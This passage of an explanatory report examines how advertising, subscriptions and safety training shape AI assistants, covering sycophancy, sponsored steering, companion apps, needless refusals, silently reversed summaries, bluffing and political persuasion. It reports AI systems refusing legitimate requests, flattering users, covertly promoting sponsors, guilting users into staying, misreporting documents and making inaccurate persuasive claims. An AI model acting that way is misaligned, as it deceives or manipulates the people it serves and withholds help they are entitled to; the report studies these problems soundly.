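
A model that resists users' suggestions may also resist good corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. In half of these cases the suggestion was right and the model's first answer had been wrong. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections, both good and bad.

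## What changes when an assistant must make money?

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described their new search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix they warned that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. One of Google's top results for "cellular phone", for example, was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

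Google began selling advertisements two years later and labelled them to keep them apart from ordinary results. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the labels became fainter over the years, as a coloured background faded to white and the wording shrank to a small "Ad". Keeping advertisements separate is even harder for an assistant, because a page of search results shows several alternatives, while an answer may recommend a single product in the same voice as the rest of its text.

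### How each source of income affects answers

A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant gains more from renewals than from the time people spend using it. A subscriber pays the same fee for two minutes a day as for two hours, and longer conversations use more computing power, which the company must pay for. People renew because an assistant is useful, but they may also renew because it flatters them or because they have grown attached to it.

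Advertising rewards attention and talk about purchases:

advertising income = conversations × share that carry an ad × chance of a click × price of a click

A company can keep advertisers from influencing answers and still earn more from a version of its assistant that people consult more often, or that turns more conversations towards purchases. Anthropic, which carries no advertising, makes a similar argument in *Claude is a space to think*. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertising might give advice about stress and habits, while one funded by advertising would also have a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing this contrast, but the incentive it describes is real.

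Commissions give a company a reason to have its assistant recommend some products over others. If two hotels suit a traveller equally well and one pays $20 per booking and the other $5, the company earns more by recommending the first. This may start to matter in practice as assistants begin to make bookings. *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has opened a preview connecting more than 50 outside apps to its search engine and its Gemini assistant, but that its announcement did not state the fees or how it ranks the apps.

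Business customers reward reliability, since a firm that uses an assistant to write software or process invoices will notice errors. But they also want the assistant to serve their own interests. A shop may want the assistant on its website to promote the shop's most profitable goods, so a developer who sells to businesses has a reason to make the assistant follow such instructions.

These incentives can also affect who gets the better assistant. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models the economics of plans with and without advertising. In the model, a better free plan attracts more valuable advertising but gives subscribers less reason to pay. In some cases, users who see the most advertising are better off than they would be with a subscription-only service, while those who pay to avoid it are worse off.

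### Which assistants carry advertising?

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The entries below for Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft Copilot come from a May industry survey, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

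| Service | Advertising | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On the free and cheapest paid plans | Labelled, below the answer; OpenAI promises that it has no influence on the answer |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search) | Yes | Above, below or, in some countries, within the summary |
| Google Gemini app | In preparation | Not yet known |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Separate from the answer |
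| Claude | None | Anthropic promises no sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placement |

Google's position on advertising in Gemini changed within the year. In January, it said it had no current plans for ads in the app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In December, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) described a vacancy for a director to develop advertising there, using clues from several messages to work out what a user might buy.

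OpenAI seems to separate ChatGPT's advertising from its answers in the software itself. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), separate software turns the conversation into search queries, a language model selects possible advertisements, and an auction sets the placement and price. The system that writes the answer runs on different models and code. This account comes from OpenAI, and it explains how the company picks advertisements but not how it picks the next version of the assistant.

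In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly because, it said, this showed that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) added a promise not to optimise for time spent and to put trust above revenue. Return visits are a better proxy for usefulness than minutes, but a flattering assistant can raise them too. Outsiders also cannot check how much weight OpenAI gives return visits when choosing between two versions of a model.

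ChatGPT's advertising has already changed. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) first described choosing the advertisement most relevant to the conversation. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or for results such as sales. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business. These changes move advertising closer to the conversation without breaking the promise about answers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI explores ways to make money from ChatGPT with conversational ads* (2025) had earlier relayed a report that OpenAI was considering advertisements within ChatGPT's responses.

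### What happens when the answer contains the advertisement?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest effect. In two studies, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or an assistant built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using an assistant that promoted the sponsored books in conversation, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using the search engine, which gave sponsored books favourable placement.

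Someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so placement in search results seems to have made little difference. Most participants did not notice the assistant steering them, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, participants' accuracy at detecting the promotion fell below 10%.

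Choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people would probably resist promotion more if they were choosing a mortgage. The assistants also promoted sponsors within their answers, which OpenAI promises ChatGPT won't do. An advertisement below the answer is closer to the search placement that had little effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that keeping advertisements separate from answers matters, and that labelling them is a poor substitute.

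*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with older models, also found that labels often fail. About half of the participants shown a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it. Depending on the version they used, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising.

Current models will usually steer customers when a business wants them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. The paper closely reproduced the central result with twelve models. It also found that users can protect themselves with a short request for a table of the options. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open models and to zero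 in two OpenAI models. However, users have to suspect a problem before they try this, and most people in the book experiment suspected nothing.

Advertisers could buy a change in the model itself. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes finding the internal units that affect how readily a model recommends a brand, then auctioning the right to strengthen them. In tests, stronger interventions made the brand more prominent in answers. No company is known to use this method. The advertising would not be confined to particular sentences, so it is hard to see what a label could mark.

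### Companion apps and the user who says goodbye

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

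GPT-4o played the user in conversations with six popular apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotional tactic. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others appealed to curiosity, for example by mentioning a new selfie the user might like to see.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the baseline was probably low, since people who have just said goodbye normally write little more. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect, but a system that measured success by counting messages would still count the extra activity as success.

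In three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. But it rose above half in the longest conversations, so the tactics would mostly reach the people who use the apps most heavily.

The audit doesn't show that any company designed or trained its characters to do this. A character might produce the same lines by imitating a needy lover from fiction. The tactics may also be bad for business in the long run, because participants who encountered them were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that judges changes by session length would therefore keep these replies, but it might remove them if it looked at renewals a year later.

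### Flattery as a way to look reliable

A company might gain when its assistant agrees with users, even if the company cared only about its reputation for accuracy. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, give an economic model of how this could happen.

Suppose a user thinks a house is worth $300,000, give or take $100,000, and the assistant has evidence that points to $400,000. The evidence is imperfect, so the best estimate lies somewhere between the two:

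best estimate = user's guess + β × (evidence − user's guess)

The number β (beta) is close to 1 if the evidence is precise and close to 0 if it is poor. Suppose the company advertises a model with a β of 0.97, which would answer $397,000, but on house prices its model's β is only 0.3, so its honest answer is $330,000. The user doesn't know which kind of model is answering. Since a more reliable model gives answers that are further from the user's guess on average, the company has a reason to exaggerate. If nobody checks, its best policy is to multiply the gap between each honest answer and the user's guess by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8.

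Users can check answers, however, and a check hurts the weaker model even when it is honest, because its estimates tend to land further from the truth. The company's best answer depends on which answers users check:

| When the user checks | Company's best answer |
|---|---|
| Never | $354,000 |
| A quarter of the time, whatever the answer | $336,000 |
| Always | $332,000 |
| Rarely if the answer is expected, up to a quarter of the time if it is surprising | Between $300,000 and $330,000 |

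In the first three rows, the company can't reduce the risk of a check by changing the answer, so it still exaggerates, though less as checks become more frequent. In the last row, an answer closer to the user's guess is less likely to be checked. Cheng and Reshidi calculate that with these values of β, the company would pull about 85% of answers towards the user's view and exaggerate the rest. They prove that honest reporting is never the company's best policy, and that sycophancy must appear if the chance of a check rises steeply enough as answers become more surprising. Sycophancy fades if the model is nearly as good as advertised.

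Several of the assumptions are doubtful, including that the company chooses exactly how its model will distort answers and that users know this policy. Real companies have much less control, as the GPT-4o episode showed. Still, a company could drift towards the same policy without planning to, if users lose confidence after checking surprising answers and the company keeps whichever version retains the most users.

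The model also takes users' checking habits as given. Plausibly, people look harder at answers that surprise them, but the paper doesn't measure this. The model assumes that a check reveals the exact truth, which is reasonable for the sale price of a house but much less so for the effects of a tax. It also assumes that users' initial beliefs, though uncertain, are correct on average. It therefore doesn't cover people who start out badly misinformed, for whom an assistant's agreement does the most harm.

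Cheng and Reshidi cite some evidence that sycophancy varies by topic, as their model predicts. Assistants give in more to a self-described expert's wrong answer on international law than on elementary mathematics. But training could also explain this difference, because automatic graders reward correct answers in mathematics. A better test would be to vary how often users check surprising answers and see whether sycophancy changes in a company's later models.

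### Does competition reward accuracy?

The usual reply to these worries is that people will leave an assistant that misleads them for a better one. OpenAI argued similarly in 2025, writing that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe. Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, the companion apps' tactics made people more inclined to leave, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less. Competition has also allowed people who dislike advertising to switch to another assistant.

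But users can only leave an assistant over problems they notice. In the experiment on quarrels, people trusted the affirming assistant more, and Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first. Most people who chose a sponsored book did not know that the assistant had steered them, so the steering gave them no reason to switch.

A company's reputation can even suffer when it is open about advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which people trusted an AI less when it disclosed advertising for a product they were looking for, because it seemed less neutral. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its labelled advertisements had not affected its measures of trust, but gave no figures. If disclosure does reduce trust while hidden promotion goes unnoticed, a company that labels its advertising honestly is at a disadvantage.

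Competition should work best where an assistant's mistakes hurt the customer and the customer notices them quickly. A programmer finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, and a company can check an assistant's invoices against its own records. But someone who asks which pension to choose may not learn for twenty years that the advice was poor, and may never learn that another assistant would have given better advice.

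## What is gained and lost when an assistant is trained for safety rather than truth?

An answer that helps someone make a weapon, or encourages a suicidal teenager, can harm a company far more than losing a subscriber. Developers therefore also use written examples, raters and grading models to train assistants to avoid harmful answers. This training rewards a low rate of harmful answers rather than a high rate of true ones, so an assistant can score well by refusing a question it could have answered truthfully, or by giving a false answer that seems less dangerous.

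### Four ways of holding back

Suppose a user gives an assistant a report concluding that a common sleeping pill is safe to take every night for years, though most doctors disagree. The user asks for a summary, then asks whether the conclusion is right. Safety training can produce four different responses.

| Behaviour | Example | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The assistant replies that it can't summarise the report | Learns nothing about the report, but knows that |
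| Hedging | The summary turns "the study found" into "the report alleges" | Learns the claim, but not how firmly the report makes it |
| Declining to take sides | Asked whether the pill is safe, the assistant answers that there are many views | May think that doctors are evenly divided |
| Silent alteration | The summary gives the report's conclusion as "nightly use is unsafe" | Has a false belief about the report |

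A user who is openly refused can look elsewhere, but someone who reads the altered summary has no reason to. They may even end up with a more accurate belief about the pill than they would have from the report. However, a journalist checking the manufacturer's claims, or a doctor who wants to know what patients have been reading, needs to know what the report concluded.

Hedging and neutrality are harder to judge because they are often right. If someone asks whether abortion should be legal, an assistant can set out the arguments without giving a verdict or leaving out any facts. If it treats the safety of the abortion pill the same way, it leaves out what most doctors think.

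### Needless refusals

Assistants still refuse many requests that seem harmless. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help evading rules that lacked a good justification, such as rules that were absurd or came from an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when helping posed no separate danger. They discussed the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, so they often refused despite having recognised that the rule was flawed.

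The test included only requests to get round rules, so its results don't show that assistants refuse three quarters of harmless requests. An assistant also can't check a user's story about an unjust landlord, and some caution about helping a stranger break a rule is reasonable.

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is too cautious, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biological research prompts, argues that ranking models by refusal rate puts them in the wrong order. Besides its 141 main prompts, it includes 15 with no defensive or medical purpose, and says a well-designed model should refuse at least 95% of those.

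Refusals have at least become more informative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of the bare refusals it collected from GPT-4o had identical wording, while newer models varied their refusals and gave reasons. A reason lets the user clear up a misunderstanding or judge whether the refusal was fair.

The evidence on hedging is weaker. *Artificial Barriers to Intelligence*, an essay in Quillette, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 in October 2025 with ten questions on subjects such as immigration, sex differences and colonial rule. Between 31% and 78% of the answers were evasive, depending on the model and the type of question. The models always gave direct answers to two control questions, on photosynthesis and Pythagoras's theorem. When asked again for a direct answer, they gave one in 39% to 80% of cases.

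The essay concludes that training suppresses answers the models could have given from the start. That may be true, but questions about photosynthesis are a poor control for questions about the effects of immigration, on which informed people disagree. Equally contested questions with the opposite political slant would have been fairer. Assistants also tend to give way under pressure, so the answer a model gives after being pressed isn't necessarily more accurate than its first.

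### Summaries that contradict their source

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured silent alteration separately from refusal and hedging. The researchers created 940 pairs of short documents with matching structure and style, each presenting its conclusion as the result of a large study by several institutions. One document in each pair reached a conclusion that agreed with what models have learned in training, while the other contradicted it. The researchers then asked 22 versions of language models to summarise the documents, which requires only reporting what each one claims.

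They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate note of disagreement. Their main measure was:

faithfulness gap = faithful share for agreeing documents − faithful share for contradicting documents

Every model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gaps were largest on subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, and close to zero on political and moral questions, where models have no settled answer.

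With a plain request for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap. Its summaries were faithful for only 66.7% of the contradicting documents. However, the measure counts an open refusal as unfaithful. On safety-related documents Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Tulu-3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, failed in a way that users would find much harder to notice:

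| Tulu-3 70B's summaries of safety-related documents | After training on written examples | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Hedged | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Silently reversed | 6.2% | 46.9% |

The researchers then retrained a smaller model with and without safety examples. Without them, the model was 7.5 points more faithful to safety-related documents after preference training. But the overall gap narrowed only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and the model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Safety examples therefore explain only part of the problem. Models also tend to rely more on what they learned in training than on the document they are given, even on subjects unrelated to safety.

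Changing which summaries the training rewards worked better than instructing models to be faithful. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference data so that faithful summaries of contradicting documents won the comparisons, the gap halved, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The instruction helped most models but made five of fifteen worse, including one that had often added an honest note of disagreement, which the instruction ruled out.

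Silent reversals may be rare in ordinary use. The researchers also gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When the request was plain, between 37% and 46% of responses were unfaithful, mostly because they hedged. Across all the tests with these posts, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed a claim. The posts made their claims less forcefully than the invented reports, which may explain why the models reversed them less often. If so, the risk is greatest with official-looking documents, where people may most need an exact summary.

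### Reasons to withhold an answer

Some information is dangerous enough to justify refusing almost everyone who asks for it. Suppose that a share q of the people who ask a question intend harm, that the answer would add H to the harm each of them does, and that it is worth V to each of the others. Refusing is better if:

q × H > (1 − q) × V

If one in a million people who ask a question intends harm, refusing to answer it is justified only if the extra harm the answer would help that person do is about a million times its value to each of the others. Detailed help with making a virus more contagious could meet that condition, but advice about which cleaning products not to mix almost certainly doesn't. The extra harm is smaller if the person could have found the same information in a library.

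Assistants also serve many vulnerable people and usually can't tell which users they are. A question about a fatal dose may come from a nurse or from someone in despair. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 in which the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Excessive caution also does more harm at scale, because an assistant may repeat a needless refusal whenever someone asks the same question.

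Companies also have legal reasons to make their assistants cautious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. A company can reduce this kind of risk by making its assistant more accurate or, more cheaply, by having it answer fewer questions.

### Withholding information for someone's own good

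Epistemic paternalism means controlling what information people get, without asking them, for the good of their own beliefs or welfare. Refusing to help someone make a dangerous virus isn't paternalism, because it protects other people.

In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended withholding information from people, in some cases, to protect them from error, with the courtroom as a leading example. Judges keep certain relevant evidence from juries, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors may give it too much weight and reach the wrong verdict. Goldman accepted that people should reason from all the evidence they have, but denied that others must therefore give them all the available evidence. Whether withholding evidence is acceptable depends on who does it, how they choose what to withhold, what the audience is like and whether it has other sources.

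Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), sets two conditions for justifying interference meant to improve people's beliefs. This aim must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones. The evidence must also make it very likely that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs than under the alternatives. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such interference is sometimes necessary because people underestimate their own biases and so don't seek help in correcting them.

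The altered summary of the sleeping-pill report fails both conditions. It deceives its readers, which is a moral reason against it, and it leaves the journalist and the doctor with worse beliefs about the report. The assistant could instead summarize the report accurately and add a separate note that most doctors disagree.

Refusing to tell someone in despair what dose would kill them needs a different defence, because it is meant to keep the person alive and has little to do with improving their beliefs. Most people would accept that defence in an emergency. It is much harder to defend withholding a list of a medicine's side effects from an adult patient because it might upset them.

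Assistants also lack most of the courtroom's protections. Rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can argue over how to apply them, and a higher court can review the judge's decision. A company can train an assistant to leave something out without persuading anyone outside the company, and users have no comparable right of appeal. Unlike jurors, users are allowed to look things up for themselves, but they can do so only if they realise that something is missing.

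### The "polite liar"

Training can work against truth by rewarding confidence as well as caution. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters prefer full, polished answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so training rewards an assistant for sounding as if it knows. In one of the paper's examples, from October 2024, a commercial assistant with no access to a clock gave an exact time for Tokyo, then apologised when the user questioned it.

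The argument relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and wants only to make an impression. DeVilling applies the term "bullshit" to the training process, so the argument doesn't assume that an assistant has intentions.

Better calibration wouldn't necessarily make an assistant honest. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Out of 50 such answers, 35 will be right and 15 wrong. If it states all 50 in the same confident tone, users can't tell which ones to check.

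DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward, since raters notice some errors and automatic graders check some answers. But rewarding correct answers can itself encourage bluffing. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then gains, on average, by guessing. If a wrong answer costs k points, and p is the chance of being right, guessing pays only when:

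p − k × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A higher penalty leads to fewer false statements but more admissions of ignorance, so even an objective based on truth requires someone to decide how bad an error is.

Li and colleagues add that greater accuracy can lead people to trust an assistant too much. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and users check 90% of its answers, catching every error they check. They then miss errors in 1% of answers. If a better assistant is wrong only 2% of the time but users check only 10% of its answers, they miss errors in 1.8%. An assistant should therefore indicate its uncertainty even when it is usually right.

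### Written rules on honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. An assistant can meet this standard by openly refusing to answer. The paper also called for institutions to judge whether systems were truthful, and warned that governments or others could misuse these institutions for censorship or propaganda.

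Companies have since written their own rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to decline all or part of a task, but not to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. According to hugobowne's summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic rejects "epistemic cowardice" (being vague to avoid controversy) and considers excessive caution as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic argues that honesty matters even more for Claude than for a person because of Claude's different position and influence in society.

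Claude's tendency to refuse rather than silently reverse a claim fits these rules. But Zahraei and colleagues also found that when they told Claude to reason step by step before summarising, only 10.3% of its summaries of contradicting documents were faithful. It often presented the document as satire or a thought experiment, which conflicts with the rules because it misinforms the user about the source.

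OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model does and how uncertain it is (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

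In the new Spec, OpenAI also warns against paternalism, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

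xAI has described its assistant Grok as truth-seeking since 2023, but Grok's record shows how little a stated aim guarantees. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its standing instructions. In July it praised Hitler, and xAI said an update had led it to echo extremist posts by users. Soon afterwards, users found that a new version sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI changed the instructions each time. In Quillette's test that October, Grok often gave evasive first answers, despite its reputation for bluntness.

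### Measuring political neutrality

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025, when the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from opposing political positions, and a language model grades whether the two answers are equally good. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* scores ChatGPT's answers to realistic prompts on several kinds of bias. It leaves out answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce its own bias.

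The results depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

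Equal treatment is also a different goal from truth. If a model is prompted separately for an essay arguing that an election was stolen and one arguing that it was fair, the model can earn full marks for writing both equally well, whatever the evidence. This is reasonable for a debating exercise but a poor way to answer someone who asks what happened. Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that political answers should be both accurate and balanced. Those aims conflict when the evidence strongly favours one side.

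### Who decides what counts as true?

In practice, the developer mostly decides how an assistant answers, within limits that governments have begun to set. OpenAI has tried to narrow its own role. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Users can override many of the Spec's defaults, but OpenAI still writes them, and they determine the answers that users get if they don't change them.

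Deferring to official experts would avoid some of this responsibility, but experts can be wrong. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told the public that masks were not effective against the coronavirus, and in April federal health officials began recommending face coverings. Before April, an assistant that enforced the official view would have corrected people who turned out to be right. It could instead have reported the advice, along with the evidence and its weaknesses, without taking a side.

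In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers the language models that federal agencies buy, not those that companies offer to the public. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

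This allowance for disclosure is sensible because an open slant is less serious than a hidden one. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its standard of neutrality includes a political judgement. A government may choose what it buys, but a large customer's preferences can also influence what companies sell to everyone else.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require assistants offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines state power or national unity. They also require providers to improve the accuracy of what their systems generate. A technical standard from 2024 turned the political requirements into tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, which includes questions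 about China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't pass by having its model refuse all political questions, and the content rules restrict what the model's answers may contain.

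## How does an assistant built to persuade differ from one built to inform?

Safety training controls what an assistant will say, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion. An assistant built to persuade is instead meant to move people's stated views in a chosen direction. Researchers can create one by giving an ordinary model a new instruction or some extra training, then measure how far it changes opinions and how accurate its answers remain. These experiments therefore test the effect of an objective unusually directly.

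### What makes an assistant persuasive?

The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults had text conversations with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions on subjects such as healthcare, tax and immigration. Participants could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, and on average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

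The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which moved them by 6.1 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, had found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

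| Change | Added effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
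| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The reward model resembles a preference model, except that its score predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The reward model raised the average opinion shift produced by a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive assistant without relying on a large company's model or its safeguards.

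Personalisation increased persuasion much less than many people feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to have targeted voters according to their psychology. Researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

Later models have remained persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats skilled human persuaders in written conversation. Models from different developers also still differ in persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

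### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions based on theories of persuasion. Asking the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than either moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

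The proposed explanation is that models persuade more when they make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experiment's conditions. However, the researchers varied the models and their instructions, not the number of claims separately. A model that makes more claims may also sound more expert, which could explain some of the effect.

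They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalisation:

| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | about 26 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

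By these figures, a typical conversation contained about one inaccurate claim, compared with nearly seven in the most persuasive kind. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings. At 0.3 points per claim, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

Some methods reduced accuracy much more than others. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, but the reward model cut accuracy in the open models by only 2.2 percentage points. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one, although nothing suggests that OpenAI had retrained it to win political arguments. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate, by 4.9 points, but no more persuasive.

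False claims don't seem to have been what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and continues with less reliable ones. An objective that measures only changes in opinion does not penalize the errors.

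### Conversations about real candidates

A December 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two candidates. The researchers had told the model to be respectful and to keep to the facts.

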